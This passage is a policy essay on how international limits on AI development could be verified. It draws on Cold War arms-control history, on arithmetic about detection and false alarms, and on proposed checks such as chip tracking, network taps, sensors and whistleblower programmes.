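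In their model, an agreement has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of monitoring, at which the chance of detecting cheating is high enough to deter it. The security requirement sets a maximum, beyond which the monitoring side would learn so much that it would rather attack, or build weapons to exploit the weaknesses it has seen, than keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

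In a simplified example with invented numbers, a state that cheats has a 10 per cent chance, in each period, of completing a new weapon worth 30 units to it. Each attempt uses resources worth 1 unit, so the average gain is 0.1 × 30 − 1, or 2 units. The agreement is worth 4 units to the state, which it loses if the weapon succeeds and becomes known, or if inspectors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If they catch such attempts with probability *t*, the state's expected loss is 4 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*). Cheating no longer benefits the state once this loss reaches 2 units, at a *t* of about 44 per cent.

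Suppose that inspectors with more than a 60 per cent chance of detection would also learn enough to make an attack worthwhile. Any level of monitoring between 44 and 60 per cent would then support an agreement. But if the weapon were worth 40 units, the minimum would rise to about 72 per cent and no level would work. The same applies to people who think that a lead in AI would be decisive, because a bigger prize increases the access they have to ask for without making that access safer to grant.

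Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides would always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. They assume that monitoring can miss violations but never raises false alarms. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results much, though a high rate would make any agreement harder to sustain.

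A striking case is Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime.

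Senior American officials wrongly took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but they had reasons for suspicion. Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, until the defection of Saddam's son-in-law exposed it, and it planned to resume work once sanctions ended. A government hiding weapons would have guarded the same buildings as a frightened one, so officials could not tell from the refusals alone which kind they were facing.

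A state may also oppose inspections to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed them because some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". If France had found out, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise, in the Locarno treaty, to defend it against Germany. The great powers limited large warships, which their spies could count without anyone's permission, but reached no agreement on land and air forces. A government whose AI data centres were half idle for lack of chips or electricity might have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

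Earlier scholars, including Krass, saw domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman argue instead that hawks can block an agreement only because the other side refuses the access that would satisfy them. But some hawks, such as Dodge and Hochberg, oppose an AI agreement with China for reasons that no amount of access would remove.

### Where AI data centres fall

The conflict between transparency and security is worse for some technologies than for others. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, discusses AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article for the national security magazine War on the Rocks. He uses two variables from the work of Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe.

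Vaynman and Volpe's first variable is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors need more access to find a violation. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If both use it widely, each inspection exposes more information unrelated to the agreement.

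Missiles in fixed silos are easy to recognise from a distance and have few other uses, but neither is true of biotechnology. Daley points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. A nuclear plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, but it is usually separate from the rest of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe think this isolation helps explain why states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. If they are right, the nuclear precedents that encouraged Baker may not apply to data centres, which serve many industries.

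Vaynman and Volpe expect AI in general to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the worst combination for arms control. Daley places large training clusters "uneasily between" missiles and biotechnology. The clusters are physical installations with thousands of chips, and their demand for power and cooling makes them hard to hide, but it is harder to establish from outside what the chips are doing.

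How easily inspectors can identify violations depends largely on the rule. To enforce a ban on military AI, they would have to distinguish military from civilian uses of very similar software. A compute threshold covers only the size of a training run, and chips, power and network traffic provide better evidence of size than of purpose. But even under a well-chosen rule, one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley lists what a monitor might ask for to check a single run, including how the chips are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The monitor could learn from the answers how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

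### Control first or disarmament first

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for eliminating nuclear weapons. Under the plan, an international authority would take over the development and use of atomic energy in stages, and the United States would give up national control only as each stage required. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative, under which states would first sign a convention prohibiting the production and use of nuclear weapons and then establish methods of enforcing it.

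Krass, in his chapter for SIPRI, thinks both governments believed what they said. The Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without control, and the Soviets thought control without disarmament amounted to espionage. Each government also benefited from the order it proposed, which was control first for the Americans and disarmament first for the Soviets. The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons in 1946. Baruch's plan let it keep them while the system of control took shape, whereas Gromyko's would have required it to give them up before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

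During the test ban talks of the late 1950s, the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin restated his government's view by comparing the negotiators to people who quarrel over whether to keep a bearskin in the refrigerator or in mothballs while the bear is still alive in the woods. Krass replies that hunters might sensibly find out first whether any way of preserving the skin works, but he sees the danger that they will keep looking for a perfect method until the bear has gone. He also thinks that once they have the skin, both will want to preserve it as well as they can. This is true only if both sides are honest, since a state that meant to cheat would prefer weak verification.

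Some political scientists still make a version of the Soviet argument. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that sharing proof of compliance without helping spies is a difficult technical problem, but argues that the two sides must first be seriously open to a deal, at least in principle.

President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal would have served both reassurance and espionage. The United States and the Soviet Union would have let each other's aircraft fly freely over their territory and exchanged complete blueprints of their military establishments. According to SIPRI, American documents leave little doubt that Eisenhower's government feared a surprise attack and genuinely meant the plan to reduce that fear. But the same documents show that the United States already had the weapons to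 attack Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked accurate information about its targets, which the flights would have supplied.

The Soviet Union rejected the plan, mainly for that reason. Krass argues that the flights could have endangered the weaker side while the two were still competing, so he does not attribute the rejection to secretiveness alone. He adds that many people believe the United States made the offer knowing that Moscow would refuse. Eisenhower's government could have had both motives, and the text of the proposal would have been the same.

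### Containment and trade secrets

China now raises a similar objection to talks on AI safety. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a column in The Korea Times by Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg Opinion. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for keeping AI under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Thorbecke infers that officials fear AI safety could serve the same purpose as American blacklists and export controls.

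American proposals give opponents of intrusive inspection some grounds for concern. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, notes that Amodei combines his plan for pacing AI development with measures to preserve the American lead. These include blocking chip sales to China and restricting distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the plan's competitive effects along with its safety benefits.

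Arguments for safety talks can sound like arguments for spying. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' view that such talks offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes new American curbs on China's access to AI technology, which came only days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November.

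All this makes Chinese suspicion understandable, but it is not evidence that a particular check would help contain China. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry in September about calls to slow AI development and the supposed danger of a Chinese lead, the spokesman criticised "threat narratives". Zhao reads this as a response to the framing and says the spokesman took no position on any specific mechanism.

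Companies also have secrets to protect. During the Cold War, a US senator suggested that Americans might not want communists in their defence plants. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, agreed that the aircraft maker Lockheed would not particularly like to see Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops. An AI developer has a similar reason to keep a rival's inspectors away from its training methods. The inspectors could copy those methods without removing anything from the building.

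Developers do not necessarily object to all outside inspectors, but one who answers to a rival government is a harder problem. Amodei proposes that an independent evaluator work inside each laboratory with the same access as an employee, though he also wants stronger protection against the theft of model weights. In China, according to Zhao, regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind services offered to the public.

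A neutral inspectorate could in principle keep inspections from exposing secrets by reporting only whether each side was complying. But Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else confidential. American intelligence reportedly used the UN inspectors in Iraq, who were supposed to be neutral.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that espionage, doubt and domestic politics make one another worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a compute threshold. Companies would keep records that reveal tampering, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories.

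The loop starts with fear of spying. Suppose the secretariat asks each developer for weekly totals of chip use. An analyst might combine these seemingly harmless totals with satellite images, electricity consumption and hiring to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival state can also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI models. The inspected state has to allow for that, so it restricts access, perhaps by offering only an annual total for the whole country.

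Under this restriction, the secretariat sees only an annual total, so it cannot tell one forbidden training run from a hundred permitted ones. Politicians, security officials and bureaucrats whose consent the agreement needs can then argue that the checks are inadequate. Some will have found a real defect and others will have opposed the agreement from the start, but both can cite this uncertainty to demand stricter verification.

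To meet the higher standard, the secretariat needs more access, such as records of individual runs or visits to data centres. This gives the inspected state more reason to fear spying than requests for weekly totals did, so it resists harder and doubt about its compliance remains.

Progress in AI speeds up the cycle of demands for stricter verification and objections to intrusive inspection. Better analysis helps inspectors detect more violations, but it also lets them extract more secrets from the same data. More efficient training methods may let a developer reach a dangerous capability with a training run below the agreement's threshold, which gives critics a new reason to call the agreement inadequate. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitoring system can make agreement harder to reach.

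Less intrusive verification can make agreement easier. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded with SALT I. Coe and Vaynman credit the improvement in satellites, which let each side count launchers without entering the other's territory. In the early INF talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept them on its own soil. The negotiators later settled for much narrower access. At one production site, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without disclosing the technical details of other missiles.

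These cases suggest that the loop is most dangerous when a check cannot separate evidence of compliance from other secrets. Daley wants AI monitoring to separate them, but he considers it conjecture that any system could do so against a determined state. His account is a warning drawn from arms control, since no AI negotiation has yet gone through the whole loop. He also assumes that both governments want early warning of each other's progress, but a government confident of winning the race might not want it.

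### Refusing checks as a way to obstruct

A government can also use the fear of espionage as an excuse. During the first INF talks, the Soviet Union rejected American inspection proposals as a way of discovering the strengths and weaknesses of its weapons. Memoirs and Politburo accounts cited by Coe and Vaynman show that Soviet leaders later concluded the military had resisted more to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. More limited inspections might embarrass the generals but would hardly affect the military balance.

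American negotiators did not have this unusually direct evidence of motive during the first talks. They could see that some Soviet fears were reasonable, because their own side had decided that unrestricted inspections were too dangerous. But the Soviet military could also use those fears to resist access that posed little risk.

The Soviet Union rejected all intrusive inspection less often than American officials sometimes claimed. In one count reported by SIPRI, six of nine Soviet verification proposals included some intrusive monitoring, compared with 20 of 22 American ones. These figures are weak evidence of sincerity, because both governments sometimes made proposals they expected the other to reject.

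Insisting on broad principles can delay an agreement as effectively as demanding foolproof monitoring, and Krass observes that negotiators can hide insincerity behind vague principles just as easily. In 1961, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a joint statement of principles for disarmament negotiations. The American adviser John McCloy then insisted that inspectors be able to check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. His Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, replied that his government favoured strict control over disarmament but opposed control over armaments.

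The Soviet negotiator Valerian Zorin had a serious reason to oppose inspection of the weapons a state kept, since a list of them could serve as a list of targets. But his position would have made any numerical limit impossible to verify, because inspectors who watch a state destroy a hundred missiles can't tell whether it has kept to the limit unless they can count the rest. A state that rejects one form of access for good reason still has to offer another if it wants other states to put much trust in its promise.

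Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. His statement, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), did not explain how either government would verify this. The broad principle may still be useful in itself or lead to a firmer agreement, but it would become obstructive if either government later used it as a reason to reject checks that it could safely accept.

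Refusal can come from the United States as well as China. In a speech at the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. He objected to the rules themselves, so safer inspections would not have resolved his objection.

Governments that fear intrusive inspection can still share less sensitive information. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue that Bessent outlined before the summit would include exchanging methods for testing advanced models. Companies could also publish more of their own test results, which would reveal far less than a foreign inspector could learn inside a laboratory. The research group Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety evaluation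 results alongside any release in the past year, according to The Korea Times.

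## How much undetected cheating an agreement can tolerate

After two governments agree on what inspectors may see, they still have to decide how much undetected cheating they can tolerate. Simple arithmetic suggests that people who demand near-complete verification and people who accept less disagree more about how much a successful breach would be worth, and how quickly the cheater could use it, than about the quality of the instruments, even though they often argue about the instruments.

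### When cheating pays

Suppose a state expects to gain *G* from a breach, and inspectors have a probability *p* of catching it. Suppose also that if they catch it, they do so early enough that the state loses the gain, and it suffers a penalty *L*, such as sanctions or the collapse of an agreement it valued. On average, the state then gains (1 − *p*) × *G* and loses *p* × *L*, so cheating leaves it worse off on average when *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*).

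As a hypothetical example, if the penalty is four times the gain, any chance of detection above 20 per cent deters the state. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must be above 90 per cent, so instruments that deter cheating in the first case could fail to deter it in the second.

If detection comes too late to take the gain away, the state keeps *G* whether or not it is caught, so *p* must exceed *G*/*L* to deter cheating. With a penalty of four times the gain, the threshold rises only from 20 to 25 per cent. But if the gain is at least as large as the penalty, no detection rate is high enough to deter cheating, because even a state certain of getting caught would lose nothing overall.

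Someone who thinks a hidden AI programme could win a permanent lead sets *G* far above any likely penalty, and will want near-certain detection however good the sensors are. They could accept much weaker checks if they expected the programme to gain only a few months' advantage. A large expected gain may also make detection harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the benefits of a violation may look so large that states would spend billions of dollars to defeat verification.

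Whether a state is deterred from cheating depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator of SALT II, suspected that US monitoring was better than the Soviet Union thought, and that releasing more information about it would make Soviet leaders more wary of cheating. Krass reports this in his chapter for SIPRI and adds that some uncertainty about what the other side can see is also a useful deterrent.

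In SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, Krass argues that even a small chance of being caught in a major violation inhibits a state that has publicly committed itself to a treaty. The Heritage Foundation described the belief that the mere possibility of detection deters violations as one of the false assumptions of the SALT period. Either view could be right, depending on the penalty. A small chance of detection may deter a state that expects severe consequences but will not deter one that expects only a diplomatic complaint.

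A similar disagreement arose over underground nuclear tests, even though analysts could calculate the chance of detecting one. They knew the background noise level at each seismograph and how signals weakened with distance. They could combine the stations' detection probabilities to design a network that would detect an explosion of a given strength anywhere in the world with a known probability.

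But they could not calculate how high that probability should be. Krass describes one standard of about 90 per cent, for a government that wants assurance, and another of about 30 per cent, which assumes that this would be enough to deter a violator. If a violator who is caught loses the gain from testing, 30 per cent is enough only when the penalty is more than about 2.3 times that gain. Krass saw no objective way to choose between the standards, because nobody could measure the advantage of secretly testing small warheads or the political damage from getting caught.

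He also considered game theory, the mathematics of such decisions, "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems because of the simplifications it requires. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, used it anyway to clarify the structure of the decisions, not to make numerical predictions. Similarly, the inequalities cannot give a government the right detection rate, but they can show what it must believe about gains and penalties to consider a given rate sufficient.

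### Catching a breach in time

An early check can deter cheating better than a more reliable late one, because a state caught early loses the gain as well as suffering the penalty. Suppose a secret project would produce a gain of 10 units, and the penalty for getting caught is 8 units. Checks with a 60 per cent chance of exposing the project before it succeeds would deter it, since deterrence requires a chance above 10/18, or about 56 per cent. Checks with a 90 per cent chance of exposing it after it succeeds would not deter it, because the state would keep its 10 units and expect to lose only 7.2.

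If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of noticing a hidden project each month, they would have a 72 per cent chance of finding it within a year but only 27 per cent within three months. Faster AI progress could therefore weaken an agreement even if sensors worked as well as before, because a hidden project would need less time to succeed.

Governments also need time to confirm a finding and respond. A delay like the one in the INF case, which lasted more than five years, could turn an early detection of a hidden AI project into a late one.

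### How large a secret programme can be

Adequate verification also requires a decision about which breaches are too small to matter. Krass gives the example of Frank von Hippel and Barbara Levi, who proposed in 1984 to ban the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. They would have considered the ban adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production that exceeded a tenth of the existing US stockpile over ten years.

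Monitors could therefore miss 1 per cent of the stockpile each year, which was 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or 1 tonne of weapon-grade plutonium. Krass found it hard to imagine that such a small addition would upset the strategic balance, but it would be enough for at least 1,000 nuclear weapons a year. Harold Brown warned that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the New York Times.

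Both reactions are reasonable. By the same calculation, the United States already had enough material for at least 100,000 weapons. Krass also points out that a cheating state would have to turn the material into weapons, provide missiles or aircraft to carry them, and include the weapons in its military plans, all in secret. He expected people to overlook these qualifications in a public debate about 1,000 hidden bombs.

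Even an honest state cannot account for everything it has produced. Acton (2009), in lecture slides on fissile material, reports that American records implied 102.3 tonnes of plutonium, but the United States measured 99.5 tonnes. The gap of 2.8 tonnes is nearly three times what monitors of the proposed ban could have missed in a year. Britain measured 0.29 tonnes more plutonium than its records implied. Acton concludes that honest accounting would still leave an uncertainty of at least a few per cent of production.

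Chip inventories could have the same problem. If a state declared 5 million AI chips and its records were accurate to within 2 per cent, inspectors could be unsure about as many as 100,000 chips even if nobody was cheating. Whether an agreement could tolerate this would depend on what a secret project could do with that many chips.

How much undetected cheating an agreement could tolerate would also depend on how much AI development it allowed. In 1961, Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's chief science adviser, made the equivalent argument about nuclear weapons. Ten hidden weapons add 0.2 per cent to an arsenal of 5,000 but 20 per cent to an arsenal of 50. As two distrustful states disarm, they can therefore tolerate less uncertainty about each other's weapons and need more inspection. Wiesner's graph of this relationship, now called the Wiesner curve, implies that states close to full disarmament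 would need an intolerable amount of inspection.

Krass thought the curve useful in some special cases but misleading as a general rule. He argued that if the curve held, demands for verification should have eased as arsenals grew after 1961, but they had become stricter. Wiesner counted weapons and ignored improvements in their accuracy and reliability. He also assumed that politicians would worry about a violation in proportion to its military importance, but many had come to believe that even a small advantage mattered politically.

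Krass mainly objected to the assumption that distrust would stay constant while states disarmed. The legal scholar Richard Falk had argued earlier that disarmament would either create more trust as it went along or not get very far. Krass agreed, and cited psychological experiments in which people who had already cooperated trusted each other more in later competition. But this doesn't explain how hostile states would start disarming, since they will not do so until they have the trust that comes only from disarming.

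The historical part of Krass's case is weaker than his objection about trust. He says that both arsenals had grown substantially, but also that the United States did not have many more nuclear weapons in 1984 than in 1960. Wiesner could also reply that his curve describes what happens at a given level of distrust, and that distrust had grown. Acton treats the matter as unsettled. He asks whether successful verification builds confidence in a state's intentions, and how small the acceptable uncertainty would really have to be at zero weapons.

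If Wiesner was even partly right, a complete pause in AI development would be harder to verify adequately than a limit on it. A secret training run might be the most advanced in the world during a pause, but it would have many legal competitors under a generous limit. Governments that distrust each other might therefore start with a generous limit and tighten it as their checks and confidence improve.

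### Adding checks together

An agreement can reach its required detection rate by combining checks that each fall short of it. Suppose it uses three, with chances of 40, 30 and 30 per cent of catching a given breach. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29 per cent, so together they catch it about 71 per cent of the time. High detection rates require many more checks, though. A system made only of independent 30 per cent checks would need seven to exceed 90 per cent and thirteen to exceed 99 per cent.

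Checks that share a weak point are less likely to catch cheating. If all three rely on a state's own list of its data centres, a secret project at an unlisted site escapes every one of them, and a state that knows this will choose such a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which sets out six layers of checks, warns that researchers still have only a limited understanding of how to combine mechanisms without creating new vulnerabilities.

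An additional check is therefore most useful when it fails for different reasons than the existing ones. Krass gives the example of comparing a state's declarations with another state's intelligence. A government that submits false figures still needs the true ones for its own planning, so it has to keep two sets of accounts. A larger deception involves more people and agencies, which raises the risk of exposure. The government also doesn't know which of its false figures foreign intelligence could contradict.

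Honest mistakes, as well as cheating, will produce discrepancies. A state that challenges a reported figure may have to reveal how much it knows, which could endanger its sources. If it stays silent, its suspicion may grow.

Some checks are almost useless for detecting a particular breach. The US National Academies judged that satellites and other remote sensors would probably have a low chance of finding a secret store of nuclear weapons. Even without shielding, the weapons' radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres, and the owner could move them in ordinary commercial vans. More satellites would raise the cost of monitoring much faster than the chance of finding the store.

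Repeated cheating is easier to catch than a single breach. If each of ten small breaches has an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, inspectors have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. A state that builds up a programme in small steps may therefore face a larger risk than it would from any one step, provided the other side treats one discovery as a reason to look for more.

### The price of sensitivity

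A high detection rate means little unless the false alarm rate is also known. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 sites and one is in breach. Their instruments have a 90 per cent chance of raising an alarm at the guilty site and a 1 per cent chance at each innocent one. The inspectors can expect 0.9 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so each alarm has only about an 8 per cent chance of being correct.

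Inspectors can make far fewer false accusations if they check each suspicious site again by an independent method. If that method has the same error rates, a site that fails both checks is in breach about 89 per cent of the time. But the chance of catching the real breach falls to 81 per cent, because it has to fail both checks. Inspectors also need permission to visit about ten innocent sites, which the inspected state may regard as harassment or spying.

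O'Neill criticises the practice of rating verification by its detection rate alone. In 1979, American intelligence called a detection chance of 90 to 100 per cent "high confidence" and a chance of 10 to 50 per cent "low". An inspector could score perfectly on this scale by treating every piece of evidence as proof of cheating. O'Neill adds that the decision to accuse should depend partly on how likely cheating seemed beforehand, so two rational governments with different prior estimates can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

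O'Neill also found, more surprisingly, that a better system can leave inspectors less certain what an alarm means. Suppose a weak system detects half of all breaches and raises false alarms 5 per cent of the time. If the other state has a 50 per cent chance of cheating, an alarm is right about 91 per cent of the time. Now suppose a better system detects 80 per cent of breaches, raises false alarms only 2 per cent of the time, and deters the other state so strongly that its chance of cheating falls to 2 per cent. Because cheating has become rare, an alarm is now right only about 45 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the effect follows from O'Neill's reasoning.

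O'Neill concludes that the Reagan administration was mistaken to concentrate on removing ambiguity, and that opponents could block worthwhile agreements by demanding its removal. He also notes that disputes often shift to smaller matters as instruments become more sensitive. A government that once accused its rival of having too many missiles may start complaining about the missiles' details instead.

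Weak evidence also lets people keep the beliefs they started with, even when the task is a simple count. Krass gives the example of missile launchers moved among shelters, citing Meyer's 1984 article *Verification and risk in arms control*.

Suppose a treaty allows a state 200 launchers among 1,000 shelters, and an analyst thinks it has 250. The state opens 50 randomly chosen shelters to satellite view. The analyst should expect to see 10 launchers if the state is complying and 12.5 if it is cheating. A count of 11 is almost equally likely in either case. An analyst who began 80 per cent sure of cheating should still be about 79 per cent sure, and one who began at 10 per cent should stay near 10.

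The problem in this example is the small sample. If the owner opened 500 shelters, the expected counts would be 100 and 125, and the actual count would rarely fit both. But the satellites would also show where about half the launchers were, which might help the other side plan an attack.

### What can be measured

Researchers can measure some of the quantities the two sides disagree about. They could hide a training run at one of many cooperating data centres, ask inspectors to find it, and record how often the inspectors succeed, how long they take and how many innocent sites they accuse. The results would apply only to the kinds of evasion the researchers thought to try.

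Such measurements would improve on current estimates for AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms in order of priority within groups, but bases the order on an informal assessment of their costs and benefits. Nuclear history does not supply a reliable detection rate either, because the clean record of the strongest systems Baker studied is based on at most a few known attempts at serious violations. A system that catches half of all violations would still catch three out of three one time in eight, and the record omits any attempts that nobody noticed.

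Without good measurements, people can exaggerate either how well monitoring works or how easy it is to evade. Krass complained in the 1980s about enthusiasts who reassured the public that satellites could read car licence plates, and about alarmists who invented bizarre schemes for evading every monitor.

How much risk a country should accept and how severely it should punish a violation are political judgements that no trial could settle. The value of an AI lead is also partly a judgement, but researchers could inform it by studying how much a secret run of a given size would improve a state's models and how soon its rivals would catch up. For people who fear a decisive lead, this evidence might narrow the dispute more than a better sensor would, since their threshold depends mainly on how much the lead is worth. Governments could also make the penalty less uncertain by agreeing in advance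 on how they would respond to a violation.

Some measurements will be harder to make later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether the major powers could make a secret data centre much less likely by starting to track all AI chips now. The longer they wait, the more chips will change hands, break or disappear without a record, and the larger the error in any inventory inspectors later use.

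## Whether breaches of limits on AI development can be detected

Most plans for verifying limits on AI development depend on an inventory of chips. Training a large model also takes data, algorithms, skilled staff and electricity, and inspectors could in principle count any of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, compares these resources by how narrowly each serves large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Algorithms are specialised but take up almost no space. Electricity comes from large power stations but has many other uses. High-end AI chips are easier to account for, because they are fairly specialised and a large training run needs thousands of them, usually in buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling equipment.

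The chips also come from very few suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips use. Inspectors at these companies could record each new chip and track it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that no state could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips.

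Baker and colleagues say that, besides finding the chips, inspectors must confirm that declared work is what the operator claims, that it obeys the rules, and that declared chips are not used for undeclared work. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation at a declared data centre but a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a well-informed cheat would use a hidden one and face a 30 per cent risk of detection. Extra checks at declared data centres would not raise that risk.

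### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all of these tasks. They designed the layers for activities that use thousands of AI chips over several months, and assumed that a determined major government would try to evade them. They compare the layers' reliability and readiness in words, without giving percentages or set-up times in months.

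Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the most direct evidence. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could keep a signed record of the code and data behind each model. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they doubt that current versions would withstand an attack by a capable state. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If the protection failed, the inspected state might also lose the models and data that the records describe.

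Network taps are separate devices that record data passing between chips or servers. Analysts check whether the traffic fits the work the operator declared. Operators could add taps to existing data centres, but the most thorough versions would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. Taps further away record only part of the traffic. The traffic can include sensitive data, and if the operator encrypts the traffic, inspectors need the key. Baker and colleagues list the analysis as an open research problem, since nobody has a complete method for showing that a group of chips ran only the declared work.

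Sensors could measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would compare the readings with the declared computation and re-run random pieces of it on their own chips to check whether the results match. The readings reveal little about a model but show how heavily a state is using its data centres. The readings are also imprecise. If inspectors could account for the work of 100,000 chips to within 5 per cent, they might miss the work of 5,000, which is a large operation by Baker and colleagues' definition. Greater precision might take one sensor per chip, and therefore millions.

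Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use. Many people could be in a position to report a breach. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, and neither list is likely to include everyone who built or maintained the data centres. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in person and reward reports that other evidence confirms, which would discourage false accusations. Inconsistencies in staff interviews, another layer of verification, might expose a violation even if nobody meant to reveal it. The parties could protect unrelated secrets by limiting both whistleblower reports and interviews to agreed questions.

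Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well both methods work. A government could involve only a few loyal people in a violation and watch them closely, and AI may reduce the number needed by doing more of the research.

The remaining layer is national intelligence work, such as spying and intercepting communications. It doesn't require the inspected state's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But other governments can't easily check what an agency claims to have found. An agency that breaks into a company to look for a violation may also take anything else it finds useful.

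Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, although some share weaknesses. A small, loyal team would be a problem for both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Taps and sensors record nothing at sites that inspectors don't know about, so Baker and colleagues combine them with checks on samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. The layers can also strengthen one another. A state that wanted to deceive inspectors by altering its chips would need engineers, any of whom might report the deception.

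### Confirming a claim without seeing the secrets

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two rivals can always reach an agreement if inspections reveal only whether each side is complying. Privacy-preserving verification is meant to approximate such inspections.

One method uses a data centre that both states guard. The inspecting state supplies and protects the chips, so it can trust the results. The inspected state controls everything that leaves the building, so it can be more confident that its secrets stay inside. A program that both have approved examines the declared models and data, and reports as little as a single yes or no. If the result is ambiguous, the parties could allow a longer report. A report of a few thousand characters would be far too short to contain a large model's weights, but it might reveal an algorithm.

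*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes how inspectors could hold evidence of the data entering and leaving a data centre without being able to read that data. Devices on the centre's outside connections compute hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal its contents. Inspectors keep the hashes while the operator keeps the data. Later, inspectors choose hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a guarded facility for checking. Optical splitters let the operator see everything that goes to the inspectors, so the design needs no processor that both sides trust.

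If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record, however much data the centre handles. The chance falls to about 27 per cent if only one record in 10,000 is false. Inspectors therefore have to decide what share of false records they need to be able to detect before they set the number of checks.

Cankaya and colleagues have published a design intended to stop a developer from secretly moving results out of a data centre. It is not a working device, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design would not directly stop secret work inside the data centre, and it does not address undeclared data centres.

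Dong is more confident. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong says that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. That may be true of the mathematics, but proof that a developer ran one test does not show that it ran nothing else. Such a proof also depends on the hardware that recorded the event, where Baker and colleagues see the most serious problems.

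AI systems might eventually do some of the inspecting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) suggests that these systems could classify a data centre's work or run evaluations without leaking sensitive data. Baker and colleagues add that the parties could wipe an AI inspector's memory afterwards, unlike a human's. Both states would first have to trust the AI system.

### Access in place of finished technology

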